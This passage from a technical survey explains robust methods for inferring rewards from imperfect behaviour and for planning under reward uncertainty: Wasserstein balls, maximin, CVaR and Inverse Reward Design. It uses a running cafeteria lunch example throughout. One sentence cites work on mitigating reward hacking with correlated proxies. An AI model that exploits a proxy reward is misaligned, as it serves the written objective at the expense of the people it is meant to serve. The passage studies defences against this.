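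This handles the tempted salad lover better than matching averages does, and the researcher doesn't have to describe how temptation works. But they do have to judge how much worse it makes the person's choices in each situation, and a researcher who hadn't thought of temptation would probably declare 0.25 at the counter and exclude the true reward.

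## Worst case over data distributions near the observed one

The feature-matching sets of the previous section keep the observed averages fixed and let everything else vary. A learner can also allow the whole record to be slightly wrong, because it is short or noisy, and take the worst case over all data distributions close to the observed one. This requires a measure of how close two distributions are.

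### The cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one into the other, where each move counts as the share moved times the distance it travels. For example, each distribution could give the probabilities that a person eats zero, one or two slices of cake at lunch.

| Distribution | 0 slices | 1 slice | 2 slices | Cheapest way to get there from the record | Distance |
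|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record | 20% | 30% | 50% | | 0 |
| P | 20% | 50% | 30% | Move 20% from two slices to one | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Q | 40% | 30% | 30% | Move 20% from two slices to none | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |

A ball of radius ε around the record contains every distribution whose distance from it is at most ε. A ball of radius 0.3 contains P but not Q.

Unlike Wasserstein distance, KL divergence does not account for how far apart two outcomes are, and it is infinite for any distribution that includes an outcome missing from the record. A Wasserstein ball can include outcomes that the person never chose, which is useful when the record is short.

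### Three ways to score a candidate reward

*Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses these balls to infer what an agent is optimizing. The agent repeatedly receives a signal s, such as today's prices, and responds with a choice x from the options the signal allows. An observer sees these pairs (s, x) and looks for a reward that explains them. This is a one-step version of IRL, since each choice affects only its own outcome.

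The agent's true reward may not be among the candidates, the measurements may be noisy, or the agent may settle for choices that are merely good enough. The observer scores each candidate reward by a loss that is zero if the candidate explains the response. In the table below, the candidate is −½(x − 2)², where x is the number of slices. Under this reward, the best choice is two slices, but the person eats one.

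| Loss | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Squared distance from the response to the nearest choice that is best under the candidate | (1 − 2)² = 1 |
| Suboptimality | Best achievable reward minus the reward of the response, both under the candidate | 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 |
| Bounded rationality, δ = 0.2 | The part of the suboptimality loss that exceeds δ | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |

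An observer who wants accurate predictions would prefer the predictability loss, but it is hard to minimize. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues therefore introduce the suboptimality loss as a substitute. If every candidate reward curves downward by at least γ in every direction (strong concavity), then

predictability loss ≤ (2/γ) × suboptimality loss,

so a limit on the suboptimality loss also limits the prediction error. In the example γ is 1, and the two sides are equal. Linear rewards have no curvature, so the inequality says nothing about them. Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, write that for linear problems it is unknown whether minimizing the suboptimality loss keeps predicted decisions close to the right ones.

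### The robust objective and its guarantee

The observer chooses the reward parameters θ that solve

min over θ of max over Q in the ball of risk_Q(loss of θ).

Here Q is a distribution over signal-response pairs, and the risk is either the average loss or its CVaR, the average loss over the worst share of cases. The value of the solution, Ĵ, serves as a certificate.

In the lunch example, the preferred food has a reward of 1 and the other food 0, and the distance between a cake lunch and a salad lunch is 1. After 30 cakes and 10 salads, "prefers cake" has an average suboptimality loss of 0.25. A ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary change a tenth of the lunches from cake to salad, which raises the loss to 0.35.

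Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, the risk on future observations is at most Ĵ. The theorem has four conditions:

- The observations are independent.
- Extreme values are rare enough. Bounded data always meet this condition.
- The distance between the distribution of the noisy data and the distribution of clean responses is at most a known number ε₀.
- The radius is at least ε₀ + ε_N(β), where the second term allows for having only N observations.

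If a signal consists of m numbers and a response of n numbers, with m + n above 2, then for large N

ε_N(β) = (ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N))^(1/(m+n)).

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the data distribution, which the observer usually doesn't know. The exponent is a bigger problem, because with ten numbers in each signal and ten in each response, halving ε_N takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much data.

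Small samples require less caution when the agent's choices are exactly optimal for one of the candidate rewards, because learning can then be much faster. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026) proves an error bound for new situations that is proportional to d/T, where d is the number of unknown parameters and T is the number of observations, so doubling the data halves the bound.

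### Which rewards allow an exact solution

A ball contains infinitely many distributions, but the observer doesn't have to search them one by one. For the average loss, the worst case equals

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ ελ + (1/N) Σᵢ max over ξ of (loss(ξ) − λ × distance from ξ to observation i) ],

where ξ is any possible pair of signal and response. The adversary pays a price λ for each unit of distance it moves an observation. In the lunch example the best price is 1. At that price, turning a cake into a salad gains the adversary nothing, so the formula gives 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, as before.

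The ball can improve predictions because the first term penalizes candidate rewards whose loss would rise quickly if the data changed a little. Regularization in statistics similarly penalizes models that fit the data too closely.

Whether the observer can solve the whole problem depends on the inner maximization. For linear rewards with fixed weights, it is concave, and standard software solves it reliably. For quadratic rewards, the adversary may have to maximize a function that curves upward, which is NP-hard even with a single observation and a fixed candidate.

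| Candidate rewards | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with the same weights for every signal | Each food has a fixed value | Exact convex problem |
| Linear, with weights that depend on the signal | Each food's value changes with its price | Safe approximation |
| Quadratic and concave | Each extra slice is worth less than the one before | Safe approximation |
| Nonnegative combinations of given concave functions | Known goals with unknown importance | Safe approximation |

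The exact result also requires the available options to form a convex set of a standard type, such as one described by linear constraints. A safe approximation is a convex problem whose optimal value is never below the true worst case, so its certificate remains valid but may be higher than necessary. For quadratic rewards, the observer can check afterwards whether the approximation was exact. In experiments by Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, it often was when the radius was small.

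### Comparisons with earlier methods

The first experiments used simulated agents with linear rewards. Each agent gave ten responses that fell short of the best reward by up to 1, in a random direction. The observer then predicted the agent's ideal responses to new signals. The main baseline was a method by Bertsimas and colleagues. For linear rewards, this method is the same as using a ball of radius zero, so the comparison isolates the effect of the ball.

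The ball reduced the average suboptimality loss for all 25 combinations of signal and response size, for example from 0.14 to 0.12 when the signal and response each had ten numbers, and from 0.62 to 0.54 when each had fifty. It improved predictability less, and hardly at all in the largest problems. A method by Aswani and colleagues, which minimizes the predictability loss directly, failed to find a solution when given more than ten observations.

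In a variant of the experiment, the observer had to predict the agent's actual, imperfect responses and knew how imperfect they could be. The robust method again had a lower suboptimality loss (0.12 against 0.17 in the largest problem), but its predictions were usually slightly further from the real responses. Only the robust method used the information about the agent's imperfection, so its advantage may not come from the ball of nearby distributions.

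The second set of experiments simulated a shopper who buys ten products at changing prices. The observer saw 20 purchases and searched over quadratic rewards. Each cell in the table gives the suboptimality loss and then the predictability loss on new purchases.

| Imperfection | Bertsimas and colleagues | Suboptimality loss, no ball | Suboptimality loss, with ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases that are merely good enough | 0.32, 1.3 | 0.086, 0.47 | 0.079, 0.39 |
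| Measurement errors | 0.092, 0.63 | No bounded solution | 0.040, 0.24 |
| True reward not quadratic | 0.83, 2.8 | 0.62, 2.4 | 0.60, 2.2 |

The ball helped most with measurement errors, some of which produced purchases the shopper could not have made. It helped least when the true reward was missing from the candidates. Even then, the shopper maximized the true reward perfectly, so this case doesn't test a wrong behavior model.

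The first row comes closer to such a test, apparently by accident. To simulate a purchase that was merely good enough, the researchers took all baskets within 0.2 of the best reward and picked the one that minimized a randomly weighted sum of squared quantities. This consistently favors small baskets, so the simulated shopper is biased toward buying too little. The ball reduced the suboptimality loss by 8 percent and the predictability loss by 17 percent. It is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the bias, because some may come from having only 20 purchases to estimate a quadratic reward over ten products.

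### Several agents who share a budget

*Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2024) extends the approach to coordinating agents, such as a network of radars. At each time t, an observer sees a price vector αₜ and the response βᵢₜ of each agent i. The agents are coordinating if they maximize a weighted sum of their utilities while their joint spending stays within a budget.

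Their test generalizes Afriat's theorem. The responses are consistent with coordination if and only if there are numbers uᵢₜ and λᵢₜ > 0 such that, for every agent and every pair of times s and t,

uᵢₛ ≤ uᵢₜ + λᵢₜ × αₜ · (βᵢₛ − βᵢₜ).

Here uᵢₜ is the utility of what agent i chose at time t, and λᵢₜ is the utility of one more unit of budget. The inequalities are linear, so a computer can check them easily. If they hold, a utility function that explains agent i's responses is

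Uᵢ(x) = min over t of [uᵢₜ + λᵢₜ × αₜ · (x − βᵢₜ)].

With noise, the inequalities usually fail, so Snow and Krishnamurthy add a slack term λᵢₜ × r to the right-hand side and look for the smallest r that makes them hold. Take the earlier example of the inconsistent shopper, who bought two salads on Monday and two cakes on Tuesday. On each day the other meal would have cost $2 less, so the inequalities are

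u_Tue ≤ u_Mon + λ_Mon × (r − 2) and u_Mon ≤ u_Tue + λ_Tue × (r − 2).

Adding them gives 0 ≤ (λ_Mon + λ_Tue) × (r − 2), so r must be at least $2, half of what the person spent each day.

The ordinary estimate uses the values of u and λ that need the least slack for the observed record. The robust estimate minimizes the expected slack under the worst distribution of records within a Wasserstein ball around the observed one. In principle this imposes one constraint for every record that could have occurred. Snow and Krishnamurthy build up the constraints gradually:

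1. Find the best u and λ for a short list of possible records.
2. Search for the record that violates the current solution most.
3. If the violation is above a tolerance, add that record to the list and repeat.

With three agents, five observations and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound on the number of rounds is on the order of 10³³, but in simulations ten rounds were enough on average.

*Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the same estimator to drones that try to stay hidden from a radar. It also adds a statistical test of whether the drones coordinate. The test compares the slack in the data with the slack that noise alone could cause, and limits how often the observer wrongly rejects coordination.

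Both papers measure error by the largest gap between the best responses under the true utilities and those under the estimated utilities. The table gives results over 100 simulations with a noise variance of 1.

| Simulated agents | Average error, ordinary | Average error, robust | Worst-case error, ordinary | Worst-case error, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three radars (2024) | 0.063 | 0.069 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
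| Three drones (2025) | 6.03 | 5.10 | 6.53 | 5.72 |

In the radar test, the robust estimate halved the worst-case error and slightly raised the average error. In the drone test, it lowered both by 12 to 15 percent, but neither method's error changed much as the noise variance rose from 0.5 to 3, so noise probably didn't cause most of the error. The cause may be that the estimated utilities are always concave, while two of the three true ones were not.

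The improvement seems to have come from the ball acting as regularization, and probably not from it containing the clean record. The radius was 0.2 in both tests, but the noise had a standard deviation of about 1 in each coordinate of 15 responses, so the clean record would almost always be far outside the ball. The method's objective also limits only the slack, or how badly the utilities explain the responses, and not the error in the utilities themselves.

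### A bias at the center of the ball

A ball around the observed distribution can allow for random mistakes, but temptation shifts the observed distribution, as it did with feature matching, and the learner centers the ball on the shifted distribution.

Suppose the 30 cakes and 10 salads were chosen by a salad lover who would always choose salad without temptation. The clean distribution is then 100 percent salad, which is a distance of 0.75 from the observed distribution.

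| Radius | Worst-case loss of "prefers cake" | Worst-case loss of "prefers salad" | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Cake |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.85 | Cake |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Cake |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined |

With any radius below 0.75, the learner infers the wrong preference. At 0.75 the ball includes the person's clean choices, but it also includes every other mixture of cake and salad, so the lunches no longer favor either reward. No radius gives the right answer, because the radius limits only the size of the bias, so the ball allows for temptation toward salad as much as toward cake. A behavior model of temptation also specifies the direction, which is why the learner could use Model B to infer a preference for salad from mostly cake lunches.

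Whether the guarantee holds depends on which choices the learner is predicting. With a radius of 0.1, the certificate is an upper bound of 0.35 on the average loss. If the person keeps eating at the same counter, "prefers cake" has an average loss of about 0.25, so the certificate holds. But "prefers cake" has a loss of 1 on the person's untempted choices. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because ε₀ would have to be 0.75, far more than the radius allows. More data doesn't help, because it shrinks only ε_N.

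Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues say openly that when an agent is boundedly rational, their observer tries to predict its imperfect choices, not the ideal ones. Allowing for imperfection through δ doesn't reveal the preference either. They suggest estimating δ as the smallest value that explains every response, but in the lunch example both rewards need δ = 1, because each leaves at least one lunch a full point short of the best. Li and colleagues explicitly rule out systematic bias by assuming that deviations from the best decision average to zero in every context.

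A ball works when the bias is known to be small. If a researcher has good evidence that temptation changes at most half of anyone's lunches, a radius of 0.5 is enough, and someone who buys cake 75 percent of the time must prefer cake. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues ask researchers for the same kind of judgment about each demonstrator.

The example also depends on having only two candidate rewards. If the learner could choose a reward that values cake and salad equally, every lunch would be optimal and the loss would be zero at any radius. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) points out that with suboptimal choices, the suboptimality loss is positive even at the true reward, so a reward that values both equally would have a lower loss than the true one. Researchers usually exclude the reward that is zero everywhere, but this can still leave rewards that value both equally. For example,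 requiring the two values to sum to 1 excludes the zero reward but allows one half for each.

### Choosing the radius

The theorem's formula for the radius is rarely practical. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that such bounds can depend on unknown constants and be far too conservative for realistic samples. Researchers often choose the radius by validation instead, but then they lose the guarantee that the ball contains the true distribution.

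Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues chose the ball's radius by cross-validation in their comparisons. They split the observations into up to five parts and held out one part at a time. They fitted the reward to the rest with each of eight radii between 0.0001 and 0.5, and noted which radius gave the lowest loss on the held-out part. They then refitted the reward to all the data, using the average of the best radii. Their numerical results are therefore evidence that a ball with a tuned radius improves predictions, but they don't test the theorem's guarantee.

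Measurement errors can also impose a minimum radius. If the record contains responses that were impossible for the agent, a very small ball around it contains no distribution the agent could have produced. In the shopper experiment, the best radius was typically the smallest one that avoided this problem.

In the lunch example, cross-validation can't detect temptation, because temptation affects the held-out lunches too. Every radius below 0.75 leads to the same preference, and so to the same score on the held-out lunches.

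Moving the center is a more promising option. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows that the certificate doesn't require a ball centered on the observed data. A predictive model can supply the center and a second model the radius, as long as the researcher calibrates the ball to contain the true distribution with the stated probability. The paper concerns decisions under uncertainty in general, not reward inference. For the salad lover, a researcher could center the ball on a prediction of what the person would choose without temptation, and a small radius would then lead to the right preference. But the prediction requires a model of temptation, and calibrating the ball requires examples of untempted choices, such as orders placed a week ahead.

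## Choosing a policy while the reward is uncertain

After hedging, a learner has several possible rewards, sometimes with a probability for each, but it still has to act. For example, an assistant that orders someone's lunch must place one order even if it can't tell whether the person prefers cake or salad.

Suppose the cafeteria also sells a platter with some of each, and the three lunches have these invented values:

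| Lunch | Value to a cake lover | Value to a salad lover |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 10 | −10 |
| Salad | 0 | 10 |
| Platter | 6 | 4 |

### Planning for the average reward

The obvious rule is to maximize expected reward over the posterior. After three cakes and one salad, averaging Models A and B gives a probability of 0.52 that the person prefers cake. The expected rewards are 0.42 for cake, 4.79 for salad and 5.04 for the platter, so the assistant orders the platter.

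This rule is equivalent to planning for a single reward. For any policy π,

Σ_R P(R | D) × (expected return of π under R) = expected return of π under R̄,

where R̄ is the mean reward, Σ_R P(R | D) × R. The two sides are equal because a return is a sum of rewards, so the learner can average before or after adding them up. As Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a learner that plans this way ignores the uncertainty it worked to infer.

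The assistant chose the platter only because its mean was slightly higher, not because it was the cautious choice. If the platter were worth 0.3 less to everyone, its mean would be 4.74 and the assistant would order salad, accepting a 52 percent chance of a lunch worth nothing for an expected gain of 0.05.

The equivalence holds only if the learner won't learn more about the reward before it acts. If the assistant could ask a question that always revealed the person's preference, it could order the right lunch every time, for an expected value of 10. The question is therefore worth almost 5, but a planner that treats R̄ as the known reward assigns it no value.

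Averaging also works for a set of rewards without probabilities, if the researcher supplies weights. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) plan for the centroid, the mean of all the rewards in a bounded part of the set that fits the behavior. They show that even a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 favors some expert policies over others. Their own priors avoid this bias, and they derive a formula for the centroid, so the learner doesn't have to sample rewards. They present averaging as a compromise between picking an arbitrary compatible reward and preparing for the worst one.

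After 30 cakes and 10 salads, the probability of "prefers salad" is 0.976, so salad has an expected value of 9.76 and the platter 4.05. The assistant therefore orders salad, which is worth 0 if the person is the careless cake lover whom neither model describes.

### Preparing for the worst reward

Under maximin, the assistant ignores the probabilities and picks the option with the highest worst-case value across the possible rewards. The worst values are −10 for cake, 0 for salad and 4 for the platter, so it orders the platter no matter how many lunches it has seen, and the careless cake lover gets a value of 6.

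The assistant can do better if it is allowed to randomize. Ordering the platter five times in six and salad otherwise gives both kinds of person an average of 5. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has a similar example with two actions. If x is the probability of taking one of them, the worst-case return is proportional to min(x, 1 − x), so it is best to take each half the time. Randomizing guarantees only the average, though, and a cake lover would still get a worthless lunch one time in six.

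For a closed and bounded set of rewards, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that some maximin policy depends only on the current state. Unlike in ordinary planning, however, which policy is best may depend on where the learner starts.

Maximin's main weakness is that an absurd candidate counts as much as a plausible one. Suppose the learner adds a third possible person, who is like the cake lover but has an allergy that makes the platter worth −100 to them. Maximin over single lunches now picks salad, even if only one person in a million has this allergy. Maximin therefore makes sensible choices only if the list of rewards is sensible, and someone has to decide which rewards are too unlikely to include.

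### Doing at least as well as the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), take the worst case over how much better or worse the learner does than the demonstrator. They look for the policy that solves

max over ψ of min over w of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E].

Here ψ is the learner's policy, which may be a random mixture of several policies, and μ(ψ) contains its feature counts. The demonstrator's feature counts are μ_E. An adversary picks the reward weights w, which must be nonnegative and sum to 1.

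The value of this game, v*, can't be negative. If the adversary had to choose w first, the learner could respond with the best policy for that reward, which does at least as well as the demonstrator. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't change the value, so the learner can guarantee at least 0 even when it moves first.

Their algorithm finds an approximate solution as follows:

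1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Find the best policy for the reward with these weights, and compute its feature counts.
3. Shift weight toward the features on which this policy did worst compared with the demonstrator.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return a mixture that picks one of the policies found, each with equal probability.

With enough demonstrations and rounds, the result satisfies, with high probability,

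learner's true return ≥ demonstrator's true return + v* − ε,

where ε covers the errors from estimation and approximation. It also covers the error if the true reward isn't exactly linear in the features.

The value v* can be positive because nonnegative weights fix which direction is good for each feature. Syed and Schapire tested this on a simulated highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove slowly, tried to hit other cars (2.23 collisions per second) and often left the road. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, which matches feature counts, reproduced this behavior. The game produced a policy that drove at medium speed, avoided collisions and stayed on the road. Another demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, with 1.1 per second. The game's policy drove just as fast but had only 0.5 collisions per second.

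A researcher who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. If every feature is treated this way, v* falls to 0 and the learner imitates the demonstrator, since any departure would be harmful under some reward. For example, suppose a person might prefer either cake or salad, the only features are how many of each they eat, and either feature could be good or bad. Maximin then can't improve on the person's choices.

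The platter gives the learner more room. Treat the two columns of lunch values as the features, so that the adversary chooses between a cake lover and a salad lover, and compare each policy with the person's own record of 75 percent cake:

| Who or what chooses the lunch | Average value to a cake lover | Average value to a salad lover |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 7.5 | −5 |
| Maximin | 5 | 5 |
| Maximin relative to the person | 8.33 | −4.17 |

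The last row comes from ordering cake seven times in twelve and the platter otherwise. This policy improves on the person's own choices by 0.83 under either reward, so v* is 0.83. Plain maximin gives both people 5, which leaves the cake lover worse off than without an assistant.

Comparing the assistant with the demonstrator is useful when the demonstrator is competent, because it guards against an assistant that makes things worse. But if temptation produced most of the cake lunches, the baseline includes the effects of temptation, and an assistant can beat it while still serving a salad lover cake more than half the time. A researcher who suspects a strong bias should probably not use the biased behavior as the baseline.

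### Rewards that the designer never thought about

The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* has an explicit reward, but its designer wrote that reward with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as evidence about the true reward. They assume that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of the behavior it produces in training).

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that must reach a target on a grid of dirt and grass. The training maps contain no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behavior there. The posterior therefore includes rewards that penalize lava as well as rewards that ignore or favor it. A robot that takes the written reward literally drives through lava when it appears in a test map.

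The cautious robot draws a set of weights wᵢ from the posterior and finds the path ξ with the best worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare two versions, where φ gives the features of a path or state:

- one worst reward for the whole path: max over ξ of minᵢ wᵢ · φ(ξ)
- a new worst reward at each step: max over ξ of Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ)

The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, since there may be no single reward that is the worst at every step, but it was much more reliable in their 2017 tests. They suspect this was because they had only a limited sample of rewards. The whole-path version works only if a single sampled reward gives low values to every dangerous kind of terrain, while the step-by-step version can use a different sample for each kind.

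The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no feature for lava and saw only 50 raw numbers for each cell. All methods did worse when a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that this caution has a drawback, because the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava.

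*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also guards against errors in a written reward. It optimizes a policy for the worst case among rewards that correlate with the written one, and derives a formula for that worst-case reward. In several environments, its policies had better worst-case performance than those from ORPO, an earlier method.

### Sets of compatible rewards

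A learner without a posterior may still know which rewards are compatible with its evidence. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general recipe for this case. Each piece of evidence excludes some rewards. For example, if the person prefers one trajectory to another, the learner drops every reward that ranks them the other way round. The learner then picks the answer x that solves

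min over x of max over compatible R of loss(R, x).

If the answer is a policy, the loss is its regret. In the lunch example, the best lunch is worth 10 to both people, so regret is always 10 minus the value received. Minimizing the worst regret therefore gives the same choice as maximin, but the two rules can differ when the best option is worth more to one person than to the other.

The minimized loss also shows how badly the best available answer could still fail. If this loss is too large, the learner needs more evidence. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with Alice, who cares about three kinds of object on a road. The learner has to estimate how much more reward Alice gets from one driving policy than from another. After six pieces of evidence, the compatible rewards put this difference between −0.62 and 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82,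 whereas an estimate based on an arbitrary compatible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

The true difference was 0.39. The range includes zero, so the evidence didn't settle which policy Alice prefers. Reporting only a single fitted reward would have hidden this. For estimates of this kind, Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability and enough data, their algorithm's error exceeds the smallest possible worst-case error by no more than a chosen margin, however small. The guarantee assumes that the true reward is compatible with all the evidence, so one misread preference could invalidate it.

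Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues build their set by declaring how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible reward, but they don't plan for the worst reward in it. They pick the single reward that maximizes

average return of the demonstrators − return of a baseline policy,

where the baseline is a policy known to be much worse, such as acting at random. This avoids uninformative rewards that give every policy the same value.

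In their grid-world experiment, each demonstrator knew only one of 20 shortcuts. The optimal policy under the selected reward fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. For maximum entropy IRL, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. They also trained a language model's reward on five demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The reward was higher for an optimal answer than for a nearly optimal one 75 percent of the time, compared with an average of 32 percent for maximum entropy IRL.

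These results are good for demonstrators who lack different pieces of knowledge. Temptation is harder to handle, because the selection rule assumes that demonstrators do better than the baseline. Suppose the baseline picks cake and salad equally often, and the researcher allows for strong temptation, so the lunches rule out no reward. The rule then selects the reward that gives all the value to cake, because the person eats more cake than the baseline does. A cautious learner could keep the whole set of rewards and use maximin instead. Linear inequalities define the set, so it is a polyhedron, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes that efficient algorithms exist for such sets.

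### Planning for the worst few percent

CVaR is a compromise between the mean and maximin. The learner averages the outcomes in the worst tail of the posterior, so a very unlikely reward has little influence and a moderately unlikely one still counts. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use it to plan under an uncertain reward. They write the worst 5 percent as α = 0.95 and compute

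CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of ( σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) ),

where X is the policy's return under a reward drawn from the posterior. This form also works for a list of sampled rewards, where the edge of the tail may fall in the middle of one reward's probability.

After 40 lunches, salad is worth 0 with a probability of 0.0244 and 10 otherwise. The best σ is 10, which gives 10 − (0.0244 × 10) / 0.05 = 5.12. In other words, the cake lover makes up 49 percent of the worst 5 percent. The rules now disagree:

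| Rule, after 40 lunches | Cake | Salad | Platter | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −9.51 | 9.76 | 4.05 | Salad |
| CVaR, worst 5 percent | −10 | 5.12 | 4 | Salad |
| CVaR, worst 1 percent | −10 | 0 | 4 | Platter |
| Maximin over single lunches | −10 | 0 | 4 | Platter |

The choice changes at a tail of about 4.1 percent, and the researcher can't determine from the lunches whether to set the tail above or below that. CVaR is also overconfident whenever the posterior is. With 400 lunches in the same proportion, the probability of a cake lover is so close to zero that even the worst 1 percent contains almost only salad lovers, and the assistant orders salad. An assistant using maximin would still order the platter, but it would do so even for a real salad lover, who would lose 6 at every lunch.

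A simpler measure, value at risk, is just the outcome at the edge of the tail. For salad at 5 percent it would be 10, as if there were no risk, because the cake lover has less than 5 percent of the probability. Brown and colleagues add that finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, while standard software can find the one with the best CVaR.

They let the user choose how cautious to be by maximizing

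λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR.

At λ = 1 the assistant plans for the mean reward, and at λ = 0 it considers only the tail. If the tail is the worst 1 percent, then after 40 lunches the assistant orders the platter when λ is below about 0.41 and salad when it is higher.

In a sequential problem, the learner describes a policy by the frequencies of its states and actions, as in Bashiri and colleagues' game. If u(s, a) is the discounted frequency of action a in state s, the return under reward Rᵢ is Σ Rᵢ(s, a) × u(s, a), which is linear in u. The learner maximizes, over u and σ,

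λ × Σᵢ pᵢ × returnᵢ + (1 − λ) × [σ − Σᵢ pᵢ × max(0, σ − returnᵢ) / (1 − α)],

where pᵢ is the posterior probability of the sampled reward Rᵢ. The constraints on the frequencies are linear, as they were in that game. The terms with max(0, ·) aren't linear, but each can be replaced by an extra variable that must be at least 0 and at least σ − returnᵢ. The whole problem is then a linear program.

The rewards can come from any posterior, including a joint posterior over rewards and behavior models, though Brown and colleagues used a single Boltzmann model in their experiment with a demonstration.

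### A machine that may be expensive to neglect

In 2020 Brown and colleagues tested this program on a factory machine that ages through four states. In each state, the owner can replace parts at a roughly known cost or do nothing. Doing nothing is usually cheap, but the chance that it will be very expensive grows as the machine ages. They had no demonstrations, so they drew 2,000 rewards from a prior and used the worst 1 percent as the tail.

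At λ = 1 the policy never replaces parts, because not replacing them gives a higher expected return. At λ = 0 it hedges by randomizing whether to replace them in the second and third states, and it always replaces them in the fourth. Values in between give up a little expected return for a large improvement in the tail of worst outcomes.

Brown and colleagues evaluated the policies on the same cost distribution they had used for planning, so the experiment shows that the trade-off between risk and return can be favorable, but not what happens when the prior is wrong. They acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee safety, because it is robust only to the uncertainty the agent represents.

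### How a baseline changes the behavior

The same program can use regret against a baseline, which replaces the policy's return under each reward with

return of the policy − return of the demonstrator.

Brown and colleagues compare the two objectives in a small grid of white and red cells with unknown costs. The only demonstration goes through white cells to the exit. It does not start in the top right corner, where the shortest route crosses red cells. The researchers draw 2,000 rewards from a Bayesian IRL posterior and use the worst 5 percent as the tail.

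| Objective | Route from the top right |
|---|---|
| Mean reward (λ = 1) | Shortcut through red cells |
| CVaR of the return (λ = 0) | Shortcut through the red cell on the far right |
| CVaR of regret against the demonstrator (λ = 0) | Avoids red entirely |

The cautious policy in the middle row enters a red cell because some of the worst rewards penalize white cells almost as much as red ones, so a long detour through white also incurs a large penalty. When the policy is measured against the demonstrator, those rewards matter less, because the demonstrator is also penalized for white cells. The tail then consists mostly of rewards that penalize red much more than white, so the policy stays on white.

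Which choice is better depends on the true costs, which are unknown. The baseline makes the policy resemble the demonstrator's behavior, which is sensible if the demonstrator avoided red for a reason. If they had no need to cross it, the detour is unnecessary.

Both versions did better over the posterior than maximum entropy IRL and a linear-programming version of Syed and Schapire's game. Those two methods match the demonstrator's feature counts, which made them wander at random in this grid instead of heading for the exit. However, Brown and colleagues again scored the policies with the posterior and didn't specify a true reward, so a mistake in the Boltzmann model would have affected the plan and the score in the same way.

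### Learning a cautious policy by trial and error

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, remove both requirements. Their method, PG-BROIL, improves a policy step by step:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Score the same recordings under every sampled reward.
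3. Find the edge σ of the worst tail.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its return, giving each reward a weight of pᵢ × (λ + (1 − λ) / (1 − α)) if it is in the tail and pᵢ × λ otherwise.

With λ = 0.5 and a 5 percent tail, a reward in the tail counts 21 times as much as an equally probable one outside it. Hedging over more rewards takes more computation, but the agent doesn't have to collect more experience.

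In one test, a robot can cross an area of tall grass or go around it. Crossing has a 70 percent chance of gaining 40 or 50 points, a 20 percent chance of making no difference, a 5 percent chance of losing 40 points, and a 5 percent chance of losing 500. Crossing gains 5 points on average, so the robot crosses when λ is high and takes a long detour when λ is low. At λ = 0, training became unstable, and the policy had a lower mean and a worse tail than the one at λ = 0.2. Some weight on the mean therefore seems advisable even for a very cautious learner.

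Javed and colleagues also used rewards inferred from people's preferences between demonstrations. In one task, a robot should pick up trash and stay out of a gray border. In another, a robot arm should reach a target without entering an area absent from the demonstrations. All the planners below started from the same preferences.

| Planner | Trash collected | Steps in gray border | Arm: steps in unknown area | Arm: steps at target |
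|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |

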